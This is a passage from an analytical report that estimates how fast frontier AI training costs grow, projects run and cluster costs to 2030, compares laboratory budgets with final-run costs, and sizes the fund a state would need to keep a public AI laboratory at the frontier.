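The move towards reinforcement learning also means that growth in compute can understate growth in spending. Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilisation imply that one FLOP of reinforcement learning costs 2.3 to 7 times as much as one FLOP of pre-training. As a hypothetical example, suppose that reinforcement learning rose from almost none of a run's compute to half of it over two years. The average cost per FLOP would rise 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year for that reason alone, and compute growth of 5-fold a year would raise costs 4.3-fold to 6.7-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold.

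The data on the newest runs are also the weakest, because the leading developers disclose less than they used to. The largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It came 28 months after GPT-4, used 25 times as much compute and cost about 12 times as much. Over that period, compute grew 4.0-fold a year and cost grew 2.9-fold a year, both below the dashboard's rates. If the estimate of Grok 4's cost is off by a factor of two in either direction, cost growth could be anywhere from 2.2-fold to 3.9-fold a year.

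In Poleg's chart, the cost of the most expensive run rose tenfold from March 2023 to July 2026, or only 2.0-fold a year. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have multiplied the cost by 18 over that period, and growth of 3.5-fold by 65. The 2.0 is best read as a lower limit, because the chart leaves out newer runs whose cost nobody has estimated. Company accounts suggest faster growth. According to Epoch AI, total spending on compute has been rising about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

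The best single figure for growth in the amortised cost of the largest language-model runs is 3.5-fold a year, with 2.4-fold as a cautious lower value. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the growth factors, so some differ slightly from the rounded published ones.

| What grew | Growth factor per year | 90% interval | Period | Months to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost, ten largest runs | 2.4 | 2.0–2.9 | 2016–2023 | 9.5 |
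| The same, without Google's chips | 3.0 | 2.4–3.7 | 2016–2023 | 7.6 |
| Rental cost, ten largest runs | 2.5 | 2.1–3.1 | 2016–2023 | 9.1 |
| Upfront cost of the cluster | 2.5 | 2.1–3.0 | 2016–2023 | 9.1 |
| Training cost, "doubling every eight months" | 2.8 | – | not stated | 8.0 |
| Training cost, dashboard of November 2026 | 3.5 | – | not stated, probably since 2020 | 6.6 |
| Cost from GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 2.9 | – | March 2023 – July 2025 | 7.7 |
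| Training compute, ten largest runs | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 | 2018 – May 2024 | 5.8 |
| Training compute, five largest language models | 5 | 4–6 | since 2020 | 5.2 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 | – | August 2024 – June 2026 | 7.0 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.36–1.66 | 2023–2025 | 20.9 |

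## What are future training runs projected to cost, and what could change the projections?

Most published projections take the cost of a known run or cluster and multiply it by a past growth factor for each year ahead. The growth factor affects the result most. From the same starting cost in 2026, the factors in common use give a cost of $38 billion to $719 billion for the largest run of 2030. The upper end is almost certainly out of reach, because the cluster for such a run would cost several times what analysts expect the largest cloud companies to invest that year.

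### Three projections

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from their $40 million estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and applied growth of 2.4-fold a year:

$40 million × 2.4<sup>3.8</sup> ≈ $1.1 billion.

The same calculation gives $0.6 billion if growth is 2.0, the low end of their 90% interval, and $2.3 billion if it is 2.9, the high end. All of these are amortised costs.

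Robinson and colleagues projected the cost of the leading run and the leading cluster up to 2028. For the run, they started from an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4 and also used a factor of 2.4. For the cluster, they started from the $3 billion of hardware behind xAI's previous model, Grok 3, and used a factor of 1.9. Their figures cover one run and one cluster, but a leading company may pay for several of these projects in a year. They also repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method behind the figures has significant limitations.

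The factor of 1.9 comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected data on about 500 AI clusters and fitted a trend to the hardware cost of those that ranked among the ten fastest when they began operating, from 2019 to early 2025. Their projection starts from xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. By June 2030 the leading cluster would have two million chips and cost $200 billion, plus about $90 billion for its data centre. The most expensive government systems they cite cost $600 million each.

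| Projected cost, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading run (Robinson and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 | – | – | 2.4 |
| Leading cluster (Robinson and colleagues) | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 | – | – | 1.9 |
| Leading cluster (Pilz and colleagues) | 7 | 14 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1.9 |

The two cluster projections grow at the same rate but differ by a factor of about 2.4 because they start from different hardware. The lower one is closer to what a single run needs, since Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company clusters had about ten times the computing speed the largest training runs required.

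The cost of training runs has grown faster than the cost of clusters because runs also take longer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest runs get 1.4 times longer each year. If a cluster cost 1.9 times as much and each run used it for 1.4 times as long, the amortised cost of a run would rise 2.7-fold, which is within the interval around the 2.4-fold estimate. Pilz and colleagues also mention rising staff costs, but those cannot explain the difference in growth, since the 2.4-fold estimate covers only hardware and energy.

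Runs cannot keep getting longer at that pace. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the largest would last 16 months by 2030, longer than the optimum that earlier research found. With runs that long, a developer who waited for better chips could start later and finish first. If runs stop getting longer, their cost can grow only as fast as the cost of clusters. At 1.9-fold growth a year, a run costing $1.15 billion in 2026 would cost $15 billion in 2030 instead of $38 billion. If developers instead bought bigger clusters to keep training compute growing, the cost of clusters would rise above the trend.

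### The same start at three growth rates

The next table starts from Robinson and colleagues' unrounded figure of $1.15 billion for 2026, which is a projection from Grok 4, not an estimate of an actual run.

| Year | 2.4-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.15B | $1.15B | $1.15B |
| 2027 | $2.8B | $4.0B | $5.8B |
| 2028 | $6.6B | $14B | $29B |
| 2029 | $16B | $49B | $144B |
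| 2030 | $38B | $173B | $719B |

The first two rates are the 2024 estimate and Epoch AI's current one. The third is the growth rate of training compute, so costs would rise that fast only if chips stopped improving in performance per dollar. By 2030 the highest figure is 19 times the lowest. An error in the starting cost matters less, because it changes every figure by the same proportion.

The clusters for these runs would cost far more than the runs. In the figures that Robinson and colleagues use for 2025, the run cost 16% as much as the cluster. At that ratio, the runs of 2030 would need clusters costing about $240 billion, $1.1 trillion and $4.5 trillion. Analysts expect the hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest cloud data centres, to invest $1.2 trillion in 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. It is therefore unrealistic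 to budget for 5-fold annual growth until 2030. At 3.5-fold growth, a single cluster would take nearly all of the hyperscalers' spending unless runs became much longer.

Other forecasts also vary widely. In 2024 Epoch AI extended the historical trend to a hardware cost of $140 billion by 2030 (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called this a naive extrapolation rather than a considered forecast. Robinson and colleagues cite Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who expected runs costing $10 billion to $100 billion by 2030, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected clusters costing more than $1 trillion by then. Aschenbrenner's figure is about what growth of 3.5-fold a year implies.

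### Forecasts that have come due

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made some of the boldest forecasts. Meyer reports that in August 2023 Amodei expected models costing more than $1 billion in 2024 and thought a $10 billion model was possible by 2025. In April 2024 he expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

The forecast for 2024 was probably too high, since $1 billion is near the top of the range estimated for GPT-4.5.

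Amodei's forecast of a $10 billion training run in 2025 was far too high. Grok 4, the most expensive run with a published estimate, cost about $490 million, a twentieth of that. Company budgets also make a hidden $10 billion run unlikely. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in total that year, according to projections collected by Epoch AI. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a $10 billion run would have taken more than 60% of it. Amodei would have been closer if he had meant the price of the cluster, since Colossus had already cost an estimated $7 billion by March 2025.

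The forecast for 2026 is harder to judge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it published that October for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. A $5 billion run in those six months is implausible because it would have taken 84% of that $5.93 billion and left too little for experiments. OpenAI, however, planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a tenth of which would have paid for such a run.

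The projection of $1 billion by the start of 2027 has held up better. If the record cost grew only 2.4-fold a year after Grok 4, it passed $1 billion in about May 2026. No published estimate confirms that a training run has cost that much.

Clusters have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. They expected the leading cluster of June 2026 to match 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached about that size by the end of 2025. xAI was aiming for the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s at its second Colossus site in 2026, more than the one million projected for mid-2027. Costs may not have exceeded the projection by as much, because the Indiana campus runs on Amazon's own, cheaper chips.

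### Capital and cash flow

Run costs have been able to multiply because they started as a small share of the industry's spending, which is itself now large. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In Vanguard's chart, the hyperscalers' capital spending rises from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays roughly flat until 2030.

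If spending stayed flat after 2027, training runs would grow much more slowly, but analysts have been too cautious before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their average forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Forecasts that change this much in six months are a poor guide to 2030.

The hyperscalers' own income is a nearer limit. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. On those trends, spending overtakes cash flow at around the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter or so to either side depending on the method. The date varies by company:

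- Oracle had already crossed the line by June 2026, and Amazon was about to.
- Alphabet would cross in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year.
- Microsoft would not cross until the third quarter of 2028.

A company that crosses the line can still invest, but it has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. All five remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon sold bonds. Lenders have also been willing to finance data centres for Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

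The larger risk is that investors lose confidence a few years from now. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five compute contracts with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. According to Reuters, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, the company plans to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Such contracts make continued growth more likely for the next few years, but they would also make a fall in revenue more damaging.

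### Power

Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint. The leading cluster they project for 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and no existing industrial site uses nearly that much. They consider 2 gigawatts feasible in 2028, but beyond that they expect trouble with permits, equipment supply and possibly local opposition.

Construction has so far kept ahead of this projection. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, compared with the 2.0-fold that Pilz and colleagues assumed. At the faster pace, a site that started from Colossus's 300 megawatts in March 2025 would reach 9 gigawatts in 2029. Grid connections may still slow construction. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to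 justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

Developers can partly avoid the limit on power at one site by splitting a run across several, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. A local power shortage would then limit the size of each cluster more than the size of the run, but it could still delay a public laboratory that has no sites or grid connections of its own.

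### Chips and memory

There seem to be enough chips for a cluster of two million. Pilz and colleagues estimate that manufacturers will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year by 2030, so the cluster would need 1% to 27% of one year's production.

The price of chips is less certain. The cost projections assume that each year a dollar buys about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, but the cost of memory could slow this improvement. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, made up 63% of the chips' component costs in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, up from 52% in early 2024. A 20% rise in the price of this memory would now raise component costs by about 13%.

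Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and attributes this mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the first Colossus site, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and for part of the second. If the deal covered only the first site, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour. The actual price is lower because the deal includes part of the second site, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium over the normal rate. A public laboratory that rented its chips would face the same market.

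### Growing faster than the industry

Epoch AI gives a more general reason to expect a slowdown. It argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded so quickly partly because they were small compared with the rest of the industry. By its tentative estimates, they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, which also include xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta, probably used less than half.

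OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total grew about 3-fold in 2025. Suppose the two companies start with 20% and both trends continue. Their share then grows by a third each year:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)<sup>2.5</sup> ≈ 41% after two and a half years, and 20% × (4 ÷ 3)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 84% after five.

Well before their share reached 100%, the companies could grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that 4-fold growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year. Even doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop otherwise, since companies would still add chips every year and the chips would improve.

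Growth had not slowed by late 2026, when Anthropic's compute spending was still rising about fourfold a year. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. These figures are evidence that the leading companies can take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's argument is about what happens when there is little left to take, which could be around the end of the decade or earlier, so the figures do not weaken it.

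A projection to 2030 should probably include a slowdown. If run costs grew 3.5-fold a year until 2028 and then 1.7-fold a year, which is the recent growth rate of hyperscaler spending, the largest run would cost about $14 billion in 2028 and $41 billion in 2030. Steady growth of 2.4-fold a year would give nearly the same cost in 2030 but less than half the cost in 2028. If spending on runs stopped growing in 2028, when analysts expect hyperscaler spending to stop growing, the cost would stay near $14 billion, and better chips would still let each year's run use more compute than the last.

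## How much does a laboratory spend beyond the final training run?

A laboratory's yearly budget is probably about 12 times what it spends on final training runs that year, though the evidence is consistent with anything from 6 to 20 times. Compute for experiments makes up most of the difference. The rest goes on staff, data and overheads, and a commercial laboratory also pays to find and serve customers.

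### Experiments and unreleased models

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of it, just under $500 million, paid for the final runs of models that OpenAI released. GPT-4.5's final run alone cost about $390 million. The other 90% of the compute spending went to experiments and other research. Some experiments are "derisking runs", trials that developers carry out before they commit a whole cluster to a months-long final run.

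The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share to 8%.

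Uncertainty about the cost of GPT-4.5's final run matters more. Final runs took about a quarter of R&D compute if that run cost $1.2 billion, the top of Epoch AI's range, but only about 4% if it cost $130 million.

Denain and Wu made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total leaves out research on hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably a little lower.

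These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, but a budget has to cover the idle time too.

Older estimates of the cost of experiments are much lower. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based on evidence from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure. Their factor covers one model, while a company's yearly total also includes research for later models and unsuccessful projects. A public laboratory that intends to build more than one model would need that research too, so the company totals are the better guide.

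### Staff, energy and data

Cottier and colleagues broke down the development costs of four models and found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49%, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for the small remainder. They estimate that developing GPT-4 used up $90 million of hardware value, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. Between the two models, the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the staff share of costs hardly changed.

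If the estimated $90 million hardware cost was 47% to 64% of GPT-4's total development cost, the total was $140 million to $190 million, or 3.5 to 4.8 times the $40 million cost of the final run. The $90 million is close to $40 million multiplied by 2.2, the geometric mean of the assumed range of 1.2 to 4, so it is not independent evidence of how much was spent on experiments.

Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, at 49%. Google's own chips make its hardware unusually cheap, and Google listed 941 contributors. Cottier and colleagues had to guess what share of their time contributors spent on each model, and they warn that the Gemini figure may be too high. For the other three models, they assumed a median of 20% of full time. They put median pay at $330,000 a year, including equity and employer costs. Without equity, staff would account for a fifth to a third of development costs.

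Those proportions are out of date because spending on compute has grown much faster than spending on staff. In 2025 staff accounted for 15% of spending at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai.

There is very little evidence on the cost of data. Cottier and colleagues left data costs out. The two Chinese companies' accounts probably include them under other costs, along with marketing and overheads, so data would be at most 27% of spending at MiniMax and 15% at Z.ai, and probably much less. The compute for generating synthetic data already counts as R&D compute.

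### Spending at three companies

Epoch AI's breakdown for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai separates research costs from the cost of serving users. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs.

| Spending in $ million (share of total) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
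| Compute for serving users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other costs | – | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Anthropic column relies on press reports of the company's projections, but better figures now exist because Anthropic has applied to list its shares in the United States. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, followed by *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. A company that lists there must provide audited accounts for its full financial years but not for the quarters since then, so Anthropic's 2026 figures are official but probably unaudited.

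The new figures support Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier. That implies expenses of $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. To reach Epoch AI's full-year total of $6.8 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is plausible after about $2.0 billion in the third.

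The filing does not show how much goes to final training runs. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how much of it goes to training, research and serving customers.

OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so there is no comparable filing. However, its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the press, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which were payments to Microsoft. That is roughly consistent with reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, although the payments to Microsoft may cover other things.

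### How fast company spending is growing

Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grew 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI.

The nine-month increase that Financial Express reports gives nearly the same rate. It implies spending of $18.8 billion from January to September 2026. Subtracting the $8.95 billion spent in the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

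Most of the growth in Anthropic's costs has come from research. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the cost of serving customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the cost of compute for training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion.

Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When demand exceeded its supply, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price. A public laboratory that depends on yearly appropriations could not easily sign contracts so far ahead, and might routinely have to pay short-term prices.

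### What a public laboratory could leave out

A laboratory without customers could avoid the costs of serving them, marketing, and sales commissions. Anthropic's total costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17.0 billion, including $2.4 billion for serving customers and about $3 billion for marketing and fees to companies that resell its models. Without these items, its costs would have been about a third lower.

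A public laboratory that served nobody would make this saving but forgo revenue from customers, who paid Anthropic $16.3 billion over the same six months. The state would have to cover the remaining two thirds in full. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion nearly covered its costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss, which Hindustan Times puts at $567 million after a one-off charge of $2 billion for a donation-matching programme.

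A public laboratory would still need some compute to run models. Anthropic told investors that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. If a public laboratory wanted its researchers to work as fast as Anthropic's, it would have to run a model for them or buy access to one. If the state also offered the model to hospitals or universities, the cost would depend on how many people used it. Z.ai spent only 3% of its budget on serving users.

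A public laboratory would also have to pay staff. Excluding compute, marketing and resellers' fees, Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 were roughly $5 billion, nearly as much as it spent on research compute. This remainder covers staff and overheads, including product and sales teams that a public laboratory would not need.

### From dollars to megawatts

A laboratory that owns its computers must buy a data centre as well as chips. Epoch AI has modelled a typical AI data centre owned by a large American cloud company, with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. The modelled data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Electricity, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, accounts for about $0.6 billion of the operating cost.

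To combine the two figures into a yearly total cost of ownership, Epoch AI multiplies each part of the upfront cost by a capital recovery factor. This is the yearly payment that would repay one dollar of investment, with interest, over the life of the asset:

capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>),

where r is the interest rate and n is the life in years. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year for the gigawatt, or $8.5 million per megawatt. These numbers imply that about $24 billion of the $38 billion pays for computing equipment, and most of the rest for the building and its power supply.

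The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. It would be about $13 billion with a three-year life and $7 billion with a seven-year life. It also depends on the interest rate, for which Epoch AI uses the average cost of capital in the computer services industry. A government that borrows more cheaply would have a lower yearly cost, but it would still have to raise the $38 billion.

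At $8.5 million per megawatt a year, $1 billion a year of compute pays for about 118 megawatts, which would cost $4.5 billion to build and equip. A data centre of that size might be more expensive per megawatt. Epoch AI's earlier model of a 100-megawatt site gave $10.8 million, though it also assumed older servers. Anthropic's yearly rate of nearly $40 billion would pay for at most 4.7 gigawatts, because the company rents most of its compute and part of the money goes to its suppliers' profits.

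### The ratio of budget to run cost

The yearly budget of a laboratory without customers can be compared with its spending on final runs in two steps:

budget ÷ final runs = (R&D compute ÷ final runs) × (budget ÷ R&D compute).

The first ratio is total R&D compute divided by the compute used for final runs. The second ratio's lower value adds staff costs to R&D compute, and its higher value also adds all other costs except serving users. OpenAI's staff costs for 2024 are not public, so the table uses the range found at the two Chinese companies.

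| | R&D compute ÷ final runs | Budget ÷ R&D compute | Budget ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 10.4 | 1.3–1.9 (assumed) | 14–20 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 8.1 | 1.4–1.7 | 11–14 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 4.4 | 1.3–1.9 | 6–9 |

Anthropic's spending allows a rough check of these ratios. In the first half of 2026, it spent at least $11.9 billion a year, at an annual rate, on research and internal compute. If its largest run cost between $1.15 billion and $1.7 billion, as projections for the industry's largest run suggest, this spending was 7 to 10 times the cost of the run. With staff and overheads included, the budget was 13 to 20 times the cost of the run. The check is weak because nobody has published a cost estimate for any of Anthropic's 2026 runs.

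OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the frontier, are both in the upper half of the range. For a public laboratory with the same ambition, 12 is therefore a better middle value than 10, and budgeting from a low figure like MiniMax's would be risky.

The range of 6 to 20 does not cover every source of error. OpenAI's ratio would be between 5 and 7 if GPT-4.5 cost as much as Epoch AI's highest values imply, and 30 or more if it cost as little as the lowest values imply. Comparing a budget with runs paid for three months earlier also raises the ratio by about 37% when spending grows 3.5-fold a year. Denain and Wu try to correct for this by matching each year's spending to models released one quarter later.

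The ratio also assumes that the final runs are priced at rental rates, as they are in all three company estimates. Multiplying GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million by 12 gives about $940 million, which is comparable with the table, while using its amortised cost of $40 million would give only $480 million.

Applying the ratio to future runs assumes that the ratio stays stable. There is no clear sign that it is changing, since total compute spending at the two leading companies has grown 3-fold to 4-fold a year, about as fast as the cost of the largest runs. But Anthropic's research compute has grown faster, and if other laboratories follow, experiments will take an even larger share of the budget.

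## How large a fund would it take to keep a laboratory at the frontier?

If a frontier training run costs $1 billion this year and costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a state needs about $48 billion today to pay for five yearly runs. At 3.5-fold growth, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, it needs $176 billion. Both sums cover only final training runs, and a whole laboratory would need roughly 12 times as much.

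### The fund formula

Suppose a state pays a single sum into a fund. The laboratory carries out its first run at once and one more run each year after that, and the fund invests whatever it has not yet spent. The sum needed at the start is

E = C × Σ (g ÷ (1 + r))<sup>t</sup>, added up for t = 0, 1, 2, …, T − 1.

- E is the size of the fund on its first day.
- C is the cost of the first run.
- g is the growth factor of the cost per year.
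- r is the yearly return on the invested money, so 5% is 0.05.
- T is the number of runs, and t counts the years since the first one.

A run t years after the first costs C × g<sup>t</sup>. A dollar invested today grows to (1 + r)<sup>t</sup> dollars by then, so the state must set aside C × g<sup>t</sup> ÷ (1 + r)<sup>t</sup> now to pay for that run. E is the sum of these amounts over all T runs.

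This is the standard formula for present value. Its application to training runs and all the results below are original to this report, and do not come from Epoch AI or from a proposal for a public laboratory.

Take C = $1 billion, g = 2.4, r = 5% and T = 5. Each term is 2.4 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 2.29 times the one before, so the fund needs

1 + 2.29 + 5.22 + 11.94 + 27.30 ≈ $47.7 billion.

Following the money year by year confirms the result.

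| Year | In the fund before the run | Cost of the run | Left after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $47.7B | $1.0B | $46.7B |
| 2 | $49.1B | $2.4B | $46.7B |
| 3 | $49.0B | $5.8B | $43.3B |
| 4 | $45.4B | $13.8B | $31.6B |
| 5 | $33.2B | $33.2B | 0 |

At the start of the third year the fund holds more than it did on its first day, because the interest has exceeded the cost of the first two runs. Two years later it is empty after the fifth run, which alone costs more than half of the original sum. A parliament that looked only at the balance would notice the problem very late.

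The next table repeats the calculation for other growth factors. The 5-fold and 10-fold factors are the ends of the range that the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative gave for how quickly its laboratory's funding would have to rise.

| Growth factor per year | Fund for three runs | Fund for five runs | Runs that $15 billion pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant cost) | $2.9B | $4.5B | 25 |
| 2.4 | $8.5B | $48B | 3 |
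| 3.5 | $15.4B | $176B | 2 |
| 5 | $28B | $651B | 2 |
| 10 | $101B | $9.2 trillion | 2 |

The Initiative's $15 billion would pay for 25 yearly runs if costs stayed constant. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, it would pay for three. At 3.5-fold growth, it would be $0.4 billion short of paying for the third. At the Initiative's upper growth rate, the third run would cost $100 billion.

The investment return makes little difference. If the fund earned 10% a year instead of 5%, five runs at 2.4-fold growth would need $41 billion instead of $48 billion. Every result is proportional to C, the cost of the first run in the year the laboratory starts, so a first run of $1.7 billion instead of $1 billion raises them all by 70%. While costs keep rising, a later start means a larger C.

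### Why no endowment lasts for ever while costs grow this fast

An endowment is supposed to pay for runs indefinitely, so T has no upper limit. Whether that is possible depends on the ratio g ÷ (1 + r).

If g is larger than 1 + r, the ratio is greater than 1, and every term in the sum is at least 1. The sum of T terms is then at least T, so it grows without limit as T increases, and no finite fund can pay for all the runs.

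The money would run out much sooner than this minimum suggests, because each run costs more than the last. With a first run of $1 billion, a fund of $1 trillion would pay for eight yearly runs if costs grew 2.4-fold a year and six if they grew 3.5-fold. Making the fund ten times larger would add about three runs in the first case and two in the second. To last forever, the fund would have to earn 140% a year in the first case and 250% in the second.

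If g is smaller than 1 + r, the terms shrink and the sum approaches a limit:

E = C × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + r − g).

With constant costs and a 5% return, the fund would need to be 21 times the annual cost, so $21 billion would pay for a $1 billion run every year forever. If costs rose 2% a year with general inflation, the fund would need $35 billion.

An endowment can therefore fund frontier runs indefinitely only if their cost eventually stops multiplying. Suppose costs grow 2.4-fold a year for three years and then stay constant. The first three runs cost $1 billion, $2.4 billion and $5.8 billion, and funding them takes $8.5 billion today. Every later run costs $13.8 billion. Paying for those forever takes 21 × $13.8 billion = $290 billion when the first of them begins, and $251 billion invested today would grow to that amount in three years. The total needed today is about $259 billion.

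The $259 billion figure depends heavily on when costs stop growing. One more year of 2.4-fold growth raises it to $594 billion. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year for three years instead of 2.4-fold, it rises to $793 billion. If costs rise 2% a year after the three years of fast growth, instead of staying constant, it becomes $426 billion. A state that sized an endowment on analysts' forecasts of flat cloud spending after 2027 would be taking a large risk.

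### From runs to a whole laboratory

If a laboratory's budget stays at about 12 times the cost of its final runs, every result above becomes 12 times as large. Five years at the frontier, starting from a $1 billion run, would then take about $570 billion if run costs grow 2.4-fold a year. The total would range from $290 billion to $950 billion if the budget were 6 to 20 times the cost of the final runs. At 3.5-fold growth and a ratio of 12, it would be $2.1 trillion.

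The budgets behind these totals start at a level many states could afford. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, the laboratory spends $12 billion in the first year, $29 billion in the second, $69 billion in the third and $398 billion in the fifth. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, the fifth year costs $1.8 trillion, more than analysts expect the largest cloud companies to invest in 2030. No company could sustain such growth either, so the higher totals mainly show that growth will have to slow.

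If the laboratory's budget is $12 billion in the first year, the Initiative's $15 billion runs out about six weeks into the second. Even at a ratio of 6, it runs out before the second year ends.

A perpetual fund would have to be larger still, at twelve times $259 billion, or $3.1 trillion. According to Hindustan Times, press reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before it listed its shares in November 2026. On these assumptions, buying Anthropic outright would cost a state less than permanently endowing a rival.

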